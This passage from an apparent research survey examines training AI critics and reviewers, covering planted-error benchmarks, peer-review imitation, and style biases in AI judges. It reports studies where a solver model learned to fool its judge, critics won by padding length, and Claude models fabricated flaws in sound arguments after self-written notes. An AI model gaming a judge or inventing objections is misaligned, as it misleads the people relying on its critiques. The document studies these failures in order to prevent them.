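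The remaining option is to use expert verdicts. Experts could compare a proposal before and after revision without seeing the critique, so that its style couldn't influence them directly. They could also judge the alleged flaws, as experts did for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Those experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic model received a higher reward the closer its own score was to theirs. Because a critic could score a proof correctly and still invent flaws, experts also rated its analyses. The researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings and multiplied the critic's reward by the predicted rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy, but these ratings came from the same second model that was used in the reward. In the last two rounds of training, labels from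 models replaced human labels entirely. Alignment researchers could copy this method only if experts can agree on which flaws are real.

A model could also take the expert's place, but the critic might learn to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a solver and a critic tried to convince a weaker judge model about answers to mathematics problems. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy eventually fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques, because the judge favoured long texts and the critic had won almost every time in early runs by writing more. Kenton and colleagues could check the judge's reliability against an answer key,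 which developers training a critic on alignment proposals would not have.

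## Reviewers trained on conference peer reviews

Peer review has left the largest record of expert criticism that developers could train on. Machine-learning conferences publish many of their reviews on the website OpenReview. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) alone received 19,814 submissions, which needed about 80,000 reviews (Alharbi, 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*).

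An ICLR reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10. The authors can then reply and revise. Such reviews are a better source of critiques than Reddit, because the writers usually know the field and have to address a whole technical argument. But the rating covers the whole paper, and nobody marks each weakness as right or wrong, so the record of a rejected paper doesn't show which objections were sound.

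Revision causes another problem. For accepted ICLR 2026 papers, the public copy is the final version, but the reviewers read an earlier one. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the earlier versions and recovered only 16. If a reviewer complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the complaint would be false of the final paper. A critic trained on enough pairs like this would learn to make false objections.

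### Matching human reviews

*OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 79,000 reviews from leading conferences. On 400 test papers, the model's reviews were considerably more critical than those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which tended to be too positive. This corrects a fault, since a critic that likes everything is useless. The spread of the model's ratings also closely matched the spread of human ratings, but a model could achieve this without reading any paper, by drawing each rating at random from human ones.

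*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of similar systems. One of them, CycleReviewer, learned to predict human scores so that its ratings could serve as a reward for a second model that writes papers. Another, DeepReview, divides reviewing into checking novelty, assessing the paper on several dimensions and checking whether the resulting comments are reliable. Its training examples include written-out reasoning as well as finished reviews.

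Researchers have often scored such systems on their resemblance to human reviewers, measured by how far the predicted rating is from the human average or how many words the two reviews share. Shared words are a poor measure of agreement. Suppose a human writes, "The experiments do not support the claim that the method is robust," and a model writes, "The experiments support the claim that the method is robust." The model's sentence contradicts the human's but contains 10 of its 12 words.

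Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, trace this habit to the aim of replacing human reviewers and argue for testing whether a system finds errors. Wu and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches the style and structure of reviews. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *REVIEWGROUNDER*, make the same assumption about their own system. In it, a model fine-tuned on human reviews writes only the first draft. Other models then search the literature, check the method and results, and rewrite the draft.

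### Breaking one link in a paper

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) tests whether automatic reviewers respond to a broken argument. Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper's logic as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding, which is the paper's contribution to knowledge. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions under it are sound and together are enough to support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and the results under it.

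A language model extracted this chain from each paper and then broke one link. It did so in one of three ways:

- It changed a result. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 for ChatGPT became 0.807, which no longer fitted what the authors concluded from it.
- It stretched a conclusion. A paper reporting a 5% gain in accuracy now also mentioned "an even greater improvement of 7%", which no experiment had shown.
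- It exaggerated a finding. A model that had beaten certain earlier methods now beat "all existing models". Other edits of this type turned a correlation into a cause, or reversed cause and effect.

For comparison, the researchers made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, adding small language errors or moving tables to the end. They started from 133 accepted papers and produced 391 versions with a broken link and 540 with harmless edits. Automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and every edited version.

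Dycke and Gurevych did not check whether a review mentioned the planted flaw, because a good reviewer may leave out one problem to concentrate on a worse one. They measured how much the review changed on average. A flaw should lead to more comments about the paper's reasoning, a smaller share of positive statements and a lower rating. For each measure,

effect = average change after a broken link − average change after a harmless edit.

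If ratings fell by 0.3 points after a broken link but also by 0.3 after a change of spelling, the effect would be zero.

None of the 12 automatic reviewers showed a statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. They included prompted models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two systems fine-tuned on peer reviews, Reviewer2 and DeepReview. To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, the researchers built an artificial one that paraphrased an existing review, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the rating. This reviewer showed a significant effect on all three measures.

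The result is strong evidence that these systems did not respond reliably to broken reasoning, but it doesn't show that they never noticed it. Their reviews varied a lot even after harmless edits. For DeepReview, the reviews of the original and the harmlessly edited version shared only 27% of their statements. With that much variation, the test might not detect a reviewer that caught one flaw in ten. The artificial reviewer had an easier task, because it reworded the same review each time instead of writing a new one.

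### A reviewer that keeps a log

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested more directly whether a review names the flaw. It used 115 of the same papers, each in three versions with one planted error per version. A detection counted only if a language model judged that one of the review's listed weaknesses identified the error. In a sample that people checked, 88% of the detections the model reported were correct.

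The table also shows how closely each system's ratings matched human ratings on a separate set of 1,000 ICLR papers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Model and method | Match with human ratings | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 8B, imitates reviews | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 8B, imitates reviews and reasoning | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | 8B, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 17% |
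| ProReviewer | 8B, reinforcement learning and a log | 0.88 | 27% |
| AgentReview | 397B, prompted | 0.78 | 15% |
| TreeReview | 397B, prompted | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397B, prompted | 0.83 | 21% |

CycleReviewer predicted human ratings about as well as AI-Scientist-v2 did, but caught a tenth as many errors. A developer who looked only at the ratings would miss this difference.

ProReviewer reads a paper one section at a time and records claims, questions and notes in a log. Each claim's status starts as "to be verified" and can change to "supported", "weak" or "invalid". At every step, the model receives the paper's table of contents, the passage it has just read and the log, then chooses what to record and what to read next. The program rejects any strength or weakness that doesn't cite log entries.

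ProReviewer reviewed a paper that claimed to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene in under 10 seconds. It logged the claim and noted that the abstract didn't name the hardware. It then searched the paper for running times and processors, and found which machines were used for training but not which were used to run the method. It marked the claim "invalid" and listed the missing information as a weakness. "Unsupported" would have been a fairer word, but the objection was specific and easy to check.

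Human reviews enter the training in two places. First, a much larger model received a paper and a real review, and wrote out a series of reading and logging steps that could have led to that review. ProReviewer learned to imitate these steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for valid actions, for a complete review, for technical depth and references to the paper (as judged by another model), and for a rating close to the human average. If s is its rating and h is the human average, the last reward is

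max(0, 1 − |s − h| / 9).

This reward is easy to earn. A model that gave every paper a 5 would get 0.78 whether people rated the paper 3 or 7. None of the rewards depends on whether a listed weakness is real, so the improvement in catching errors was a by-product.

### Model size, training and procedure

The trained 8-billion-parameter system beat prompted systems almost fifty times its size, but it also differed from them in model, training and procedure. The four smaller systems are easier to compare because they all started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and trained on the same ICLR reviews. Size therefore can't explain why one caught 2% of the errors and another 27%.

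ReviewRL and ProReviewer also had the same training stages and reward functions, so ProReviewer's 10-point lead probably comes from the log and the step-by-step reading. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since ProReviewer takes about 20 steps per paper. The larger gap between the two imitators and ReviewRL suggests that reinforcement learning helped too, though those systems differ in other ways.

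Fang and colleagues did not test Qwen3-8B on the planted errors before training it on reviews, so the 2% and 5% may be no worse than what the model could already do. These systems were very poor at finding such errors after learning to imitate reviews, but the results don't show that the training made them worse. The researchers also didn't run ProReviewer's procedure on the 397-billion-parameter model in this test, which would have been another useful comparison.

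A separate assessment of review quality did include the untrained small model. Using ProReviewer's procedure, it produced a correctly formatted review only 27.8% of the time. Imitation raised this to just 29.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 98.7%. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning was therefore in producing a correctly formatted review at all. Among correctly formatted reviews, the average quality score still rose from 0.32 without training to 0.43 after imitation and 0.58 after reinforcement learning.

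Fang and colleagues also examined 150 errors that ProReviewer had missed. When the error was a changed result, the model had often relied on the text without comparing it with the table. It had particular trouble detecting reversed cause and effect, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible.

With overstated conclusions, however, the log recorded the inconsistency in 44% of the missed cases, but the final review left it out. ProReviewer reported 27% of these errors, so if the sample is typical, its log contained about 59% of them (27% plus 44% of the remaining 73%). In one case, the review instead listed missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters). Conference reviewers often ask for both, and training on their reviews may have taught the model to raise common complaints over more serious ones. If a model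 is trained to critique alignment proposals, its log could be more useful to read than its finished critique.

The log is not fully reliable, though. Two experts checked 120 strengths and weaknesses from 30 reviews and found that 84.2% were supported by log entries that described the paper accurately. Most of the failures came from misread tables or explanations the paper never gave.

### Newer models and a request to verify

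Models can also review papers without any training on peer reviews. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions and gave the altered papers to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt included one added instruction to cross-check the paper.

So part of the failure came from the request. A model asked for a review may write what reviewers usually write without checking anything. But the instruction told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the tables and descriptions of figures with the images, and many of the planted errors were mismatches of these kinds. A general instruction to find the fatal flaw in an alignment proposal might help less. The models were also old and error-prone by current standards, and half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures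 described figures anyway.

Stronger models do much better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them with a single prompt and 71.6% when run inside OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and all the systems together caught 93.

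| Study | Reviewer | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Two older open models, ordinary request | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same models, told to verify | 22.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, single prompt | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71% |

The studies used different papers and errors, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. No study tested GPT-5.5 on the same errors as the systems trained on reviews. Still, the results suggest that a critic doesn't need to imitate peer reviews to find flaws of this kind. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the model mattered more than the program around it. With the same single prompt, a small Gemini model caught only 14.7% of the errors.

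The high scores came with many comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 errors. Nobody checked the other 441 comments, some of which may be correct, since real papers have flaws of their own. With its extended reasoning turned off, the model made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors.

User votes on a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, give some idea of what the extra comments are like. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model classified the disliked comments by probable reason, with 109 labelled as false objections, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable requests for more detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures can't give an overall error rate.

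The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's study were all omissions. One paper, for example, had lost its statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reader would ask about this, because researchers can get impressive results by leaving out measures that didn't work. An alignment proposal can have the same kind of flaw when its fatal problem is a case the author never discusses.

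### Are planted errors a fair test?

The best defence of the systems trained on reviews is that conference reviewers rarely look for the kinds of errors used in these tests. A reviewer who reads a paper for an afternoon may question the choice of baseline but not compare every number in the text with the tables. A model trained on such reviews would learn to question baselines. A system that catches only 2% of planted contradictions can't check a paper's consistency, but its usual objections could still be right.

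Dycke and Gurevych accept that the errors they planted probably differ from real ones. They argue that a reviewer who fails under such controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, while success would prove much less. Results from Teo and colleagues give some support to the second point. They built a reviewing system from Claude models without fine-tuning, and it caught over 70% of planted contradictions in papers' main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it found the stated error in only 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar complaint also counted.

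Some of that drop has other causes. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match. But planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A language model wrote the contradictions, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by one model may be the kind that other models notice.

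Teo and colleagues also measured how central each error was, which most tests of critics ignore. They had a model draw a graph of each paper's claims and evidence, then counted the links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim. An error in a main claim has distance 0, and one in a minor implementation detail might have distance 5. Detection generally fell as the distance grew, which is encouraging because it means the systems were better at finding the errors that mattered most. The same method could separate substantive flaws from peripheral ones in alignment proposals, if the graph correctly shows what the argument depends on.

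Another defence is that human reviewers miss errors too. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which experts overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers, but it doesn't give a rate. None of the detection rates above comes with a human rate on the same papers, so we can't tell whether 27% is better or worse than a typical reviewer would do. If people miss most such errors, that would excuse the automatic reviewers but weaken the case for training on human reviews, because a model can't learn to spot a flaw from reviews that never mention it.

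### The AAAI-26 pilot

Besides catching errors, reviews help authors improve their papers and help conferences choose among them. The largest test of whether people find AI reviews useful took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where all 22,977 papers in the full review stage received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

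The system prompted a leading language model to examine each paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses about AI and human reviews. They rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2, and preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews did best at identifying technical errors (0.67 points higher than human reviews) and raising points that readers had not considered (0.61 higher). They were rated worse than human reviews for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38) and making technical errors (by 0.22).

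These are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more favourable than committee members. Length and tone can also affect such ratings even when the content stays the same. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

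Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinion, planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt caught 43% of them and the full system caught 64%. Detection improved most for errors in a paper's story, such as how it frames the problem, rising from 35% to 67%.

Errors about significance were the hardest to catch. The stage devoted to them caught 53%, but only 45% made it into the final review, so the system, like ProReviewer, lost some of its findings when it wrote them up. Similarly, survey respondents' most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

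### What human reviews could still teach

Records of human reviews may mainly add broad judgment. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty or scope. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about specific claims, experiments and equations.

The fatal flaw in an alignment proposal is often broad. For example, the persuasion critique of human feedback concerns an assumption about raters, not a wrong number or a contradiction between two sentences. A critic that only checked the proposal for consistency could easily miss that flaw.

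Many broad comments in peer reviews are about novelty, and an unoriginal proposal can still work. Developers who train on these reviews could remove complaints about novelty and presentation and keep objections about whether the evidence supports the claims. They would also need to pair each review with the version of the paper the reviewer read, as Fang and colleagues did.

Authors' replies could then supply the missing label for each objection. Wu and colleagues describe two systems, RbtAct and GoodPoint, that already learn from such replies. GoodPoint uses them to identify comments that are valid and actionable. If an author withdraws a claim after an objection, that is some evidence that the objection was right. Adding an experiment is weaker evidence, because authors who want their paper accepted have good reason to satisfy a reviewer who is wrong.

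Developers could also use papers with planted errors for training as well as testing. Dycke and Gurevych suggest using their edited papers as extra training data. A reward for naming the broken link would encourage a critic to report what it has found, which ProReviewer's rewards did not. The reward could also be larger for errors close to the main claim, so that catching a wrong detail earns less than catching a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

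## Experiments that change style and keep content fixed

A reviewer who has read a paper carefully usually has more to say about it, so good critiques tend to be longer than bad ones. They may also be calmer, better organized and more often written by experts. If a judge rates long critiques highly, the reason could be the extra arguments or just the extra words. For example, *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that a judge model gave higher scores to models that wrote longer critiques. The paper suggests that longer critiques contain more step-by-step reasoning, but a judge that favored length regardless of content would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the style of a text, keep its content fixed and collect new ratings.

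### Padding a peer review

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran such an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary, copied in the paper's abstract, spelled out the multiple-choice ratings in words and put filler before the reviewer's points. For example, a criticism that began "Training efficiency" became one that began "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." Average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

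The raters were 458 people who had handled other papers at the conference and knew the subject area. Each received one paper and a randomly assigned version of one of its reviews, either the original or the padded one. The originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29, on a scale from 1 to 7. If we pair a rater of the original with a rater of the padded version of the same review, the padded version gets the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

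Raters also scored four qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised the coverage score most, by 0.83 points, perhaps because a padded review seems to cover more of the paper. It also raised the scores for constructive feedback (0.37), well-supported judgments (0.31) and understanding of the paper (0.25), although the filler added no support for the reviews' judgments.

The experiment used only ten reviews, and the raters were volunteers with nothing at stake. They had not reviewed the papers themselves, so they may have found the copied abstracts somewhat useful. People who know an alignment proposal well might be harder to sway. But these raters had more relevant expertise than most people who label training data.

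Goldberg and colleagues found other problems in 24,638 ratings of real reviews from the same conference. One was that authors favoured reviews that recommended accepting their paper. To measure this, the researchers compared an author's ratings of a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper, where the two were similar in length and had similar ratings from people other than the authors. Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average and considered it much better supported.

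When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings.

The ratings still contain some information about substance. In an older experiment that Goldberg and colleagues describe, reviewers read an invented medical manuscript with known flaws, and editors rated the reviews. Reviews that found more flaws got somewhat higher ratings.

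### What a critic would learn from these ratings

The formula for reward models given earlier turns a 64% chance of winning into a lead of

log(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58.

A reward model trained on such comparisons would therefore learn to score a critique about 0.58 higher when filler nearly triples its length. Authors preferred favourable reviews in 82% of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 by the same formula. A critic trained on authors' ratings could raise its score more by approving of a proposal than by padding its objections, and could do both without reading the proposal.

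Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that divides each rating into the quality of the review, the rater's general leniency and a remainder. They estimated that quality accounts for only about a third of the variation between ratings. Averaging over many raters would remove most of the rest, but it would not remove a shared preference for longer reviews.

### Papers that sound more confident

Two studies from 2026 made similar changes to whole papers and had AI models review them. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 was instructed to keep every claim, number and citation while rewriting each paper once in a confident style and once in a hesitant one. The hesitant versions had about 14 hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", per thousand words, and the confident ones had fewer than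 one. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Same score | Average, confident | Average, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.24 | 6.73 |
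| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.12 | 5.34 |

GPT-5.5's average score barely changed, and it gave both versions of most papers the same score. When its scores differed, though, the confident version scored higher 2.7 times as often as the hesitant one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ratio was 7. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one. Agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores style, since Sonnet 4.6 matched human ratings of the original papers better than the other two proprietary models did, and better than one human reviewer matched the rest.

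Hesitant language seems to affect scores more than confident language does. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores. Adding confident words such as "clearly" to the hesitant versions also lowered scores, perhaps because the mixture read oddly. Rewriting the papers to sound like native or non-native English speakers made little difference to the overall ratings.

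Some of the penalty for hesitant writing may be a fair response to weaker claims, because hedges carry information. In the researchers' example, taken from their own introduction, "preserving" a paper's content becomes "seeking to preserve" it in the hesitant version. A method that only seeks to preserve content may fail, so a reviewer could reasonably trust it less. An automatic check of factual consistency also scored the hesitant versions lowest. But the experiments and results were the same in both versions, and a careful reviewer would give them more weight than tone.

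*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared six kinds of rhetoric. For each kind, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote 120 ICLR papers in two opposite directions, and five models reviewed the rewrites. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score, on a ten-point scale.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
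|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The reviewers thus responded most to how a paper presented its merits, and hardly at all to fancy wording. Changing how strongly a paper emphasized its results shifted the chance of a rating of 6 or more by 13 percentage points. GPT-5.5's ratings again changed less than most. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its score after a rewrite in any direction.

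These changes are harder to classify as purely stylistic. The rewriting models could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, equations and figure files. A rewrite that highlights an important comparison may deserve a higher score because it helps the reader find the evidence. Li and colleagues did not require each sentence to keep its meaning, so their results support the claim that presentation affects scores more strongly than the claim that reviewers reward empty rhetoric.

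### From papers to critiques

Both studies tested AI reviewers, which are themselves critics, so they bear most directly on how a critic reads a proposal. Neither gave a judge two wordings of the same critique. Confident wording changed what the reviewers wrote as well as their scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found more favourable comments about methods, theory and contributions in reviews of the confident versions. A critic of alignment proposals could similarly object less when an author writes that a method "will" produce correct answers than when an author writes that it "may", even though the bolder claim needs more evidence.

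The evidence is less direct for judges of critiques. A judge can compare a short critique with the proposal it attacks, which should make tone less important. But a critique often has no experiments, so the judge has less to go on besides the wording. People in the persuasion experiments rewarded confident or plentiful claims, and padding swayed expert raters at NeurIPS, so an AI judge trained on human ratings would probably start with similar biases.

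Hedging in a critique tells the reader how sure the critic is, as in "this step may fail if raters cannot check the answer." If a reward model penalizes hedging, the critic will learn to state its doubtful objections as firmly as its good ones, and the reader will lose a way to tell them apart.

### Objections made to order

A judge that rewards harsh critiques creates a different problem, because the critic may learn to always find something wrong. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) shows that current models easily do this when given signs that a user wants criticism.

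In the experiment, a user complained about feedback that had let errors through, such as generous marking that had hidden a student's weaknesses. The model then wrote itself a note for future sessions. In one note, it instructed itself to "flag" any leap, vague claim or unstated assumption, and in another, to put finding faults ahead of acknowledging strengths. In a new session, the model received its note and a piece of work to comment on.

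One piece was a business argument that customers' preferences lie on a spectrum, so a company can serve existing and new customers at the same time. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 praised the argument for rejecting a false choice between the two groups. With a note, it said the same move was a straw man because nobody had proposed such a choice. It claimed to find a flaw in the argument with each of the ten notes, but never in ten attempts without a note.

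The pattern held across 40 sound arguments. Without notes, the five Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of them. With notes, the rate rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. It also rose sharply for Sonnet 4.6, but only slightly for GPT-5.6, the only model from another company.

The controls make it unlikely that the models were just noticing real problems. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 had each judged all 40 arguments sound. With the same instructions, they had flagged 37 and 36, respectively, of 40 arguments known to contain fallacies. Liang and colleagues counted only claims that the reasoning was flawed, not expressions of doubt. However, Sonnet 4.6 also scored the reviews, so the test relied heavily on one model's judgment of what counts as a flaw.

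Mathematical proofs avoid that weakness because human graders had already marked them. All five Claude models gave fully correct olympiad proofs significantly lower grades with a note than without one. In one case with a note, Sonnet 4.6 treated a proof's missing lower bound as a fatal flaw, calling it the "load-bearing half" of the argument. The argument depended on the upper bound, which the proof did give. Without a note, the same model had filled in the easy missing step and marked the proof correct. The mistaken objection would have impressed a reader who looked only for specific objections that sounded central.

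The researchers tested these notes on sound work, so the results don't show whether the notes also helped models catch more real errors. They may well have, since telling reviewers to verify a paper raised error detection in Alharbi's study. The notes also didn't change the models' parameters. Training only on critiques could have a similar effect that is harder to undo, but this experiment can't confirm that.

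### Making ratings harder to sway

Telling a judge to ignore style is the simplest remedy, but it seems to do little. Li and colleagues repeated their test with a stricter prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation. The reviewers became harsher, and average scores for the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points. But they did not become less sensitive to rhetoric. The score gap between versions with strong and weak emphasis on results was 0.72 points under the strict prompt, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary one.

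Developers can control for length more directly by capping it or by subtracting a length penalty from each rating. A cap helped in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues. It limits padding but may also cut a necessary explanation. If developers set the penalty by measuring how ratings rise with length in ordinary data, they will also penalize critiques that are long for good reasons. The padding experiment suggests a better estimate, because there 487 extra words of filler raised ratings by 0.56 points, or about 0.11 per hundred words. Subtracting that amount would remove the bonus for filler and keep whatever a long critique gained through its content. But the estimate comes from ten reviews and assumes that every extra word has the same effect. The penalty also doesn't correct for confidence or tone.

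Rewriting critiques in several styles can cover more cues, and researchers have tested a judge trained on expert ratings this way, with paraphrases and translations. A change in rating means most when compared with the effect of a real difference in substance. Suppose a judge rates two of the earlier critiques of human feedback in two styles, with these invented scores out of 10:

| Critique | Confident wording | Hesitant wording |
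|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (a substantive flaw) | 8 | 5 |
| Cost (a false objection) | 6 | 3 |

The judge here gives 2 points for a sound objection and 3 for a confident style. It prefers the sound objection whenever both have the same style, so a test that held style constant would give the judge a perfect score. Yet it rates a confident false objection above a hesitant sound one. A critic trained with this judge would gain more from sounding confident than from replacing a false objection with a sound one.

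Such a test covers only the cues its designers thought to vary, and a critic may find others during training. Rewriting can also change the meaning, as with "seeking to preserve", so people who know the subject need to check a sample. Developers could then train the judge to rate both versions in each checked pair equally. If the versions differ in confidence, however, equal ratings would be a mistake when the critic's hedges were accurate. It would be better to reward confidence when the objection proves right and penalize it when the objection proves wrong, which requires knowing whether the objection is right.

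Asking raters for a separate correctness score does not guarantee that they will check anything. Padding raised the ratings for well-supported judgments, and confident wording raised all six AI reviewers' scores for soundness and evidence. The correctness score has to come from comparing the critique with the text it criticizes. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) presents a dataset built for this purpose, because style is a poor guide to the quality of reviews by language models. A careless human review is often short and vague, but a model that has misread a paper can write a long, fluent review full of invented details. Such a review might complain that a method doesn't extend to problems with several classes when an appendix covers that case.

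Eighteen experts labelled 1,800 AI-written reviews for six defects, including factual errors, unsupported claims and criticism without useful advice, after consulting the papers being reviewed. Duan and Li then built a detector that checks a review's claims against the paper before a trained model assigns the labels. On 90 new reviews, the detector was 90% accurate at identifying whether a review was deficient, compared with 69% for calling every review acceptable. It still missed a quarter of the deficient reviews. The researchers had instructed models to write many of the reviews badly, so natural mistakes may be harder to catch.

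Two experts who labelled the same reviews agreed most on hostile language (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), less on unsupported claims (0.70), and less still on the other defects. Factual checks can't show how important a flaw is or whether an untested assumption is plausible.

*MM-CRITIC* instead gives the judge a reference critique with a known score, and reports that this makes the judge's scores more reliable. The approach works best when someone has already found the important flaws. If a critic finds a new one, a judge that relies on the reference may mark the critique down.

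Sound arguments can help in training as well as in testing. A developer could mix flawed and sound arguments, reward the critic for finding flaws, and penalize it for objecting to sound arguments. The developer would need to set the penalty carefully, because a critic that never objects would score perfectly on the sound arguments. The critic might also learn to recognize sound arguments by their style, so each one needs a flawed counterpart that differs only in the faulty step.

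Few whole alignment proposals are known to be sound, so developers could test the critic on single steps that experts have certified, such as a correct derivation, an accurate summary of an experiment or an inference that follows from stated assumptions. Counting how often the critic objects to these steps would reveal false objections even in a proposal that fails for some other reason. However, experts probably most need help with the steps they can't certify.

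## Expert-rated critiques of philosophical and AI safety arguments

Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious. The dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) relies on this kind of agreement. It contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of how much each critique weakens the text's argument. Some of the texts are about AI safety, and LMCA is probably the closest thing so far to a training set for a critic of alignment proposals.

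Cooper and colleagues designed it for what they call conceptual questions. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions or settle them by an accepted method, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. The researchers consider an argument easiest to assess in context. For example, the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of happiness is sensible against a general defence of the theory but nearly irrelevant to a text that considers only finite cases.

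### Building the dataset

The paper that introduced LMCA in September 2025 describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. The researchers took 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. They also used philosophy coursework, debating tournament speeches, texts written mainly by language models, and some they wrote themselves. Topics included ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics, with a small minority of the early data on decision theory and AI safety. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues offered access to a larger version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

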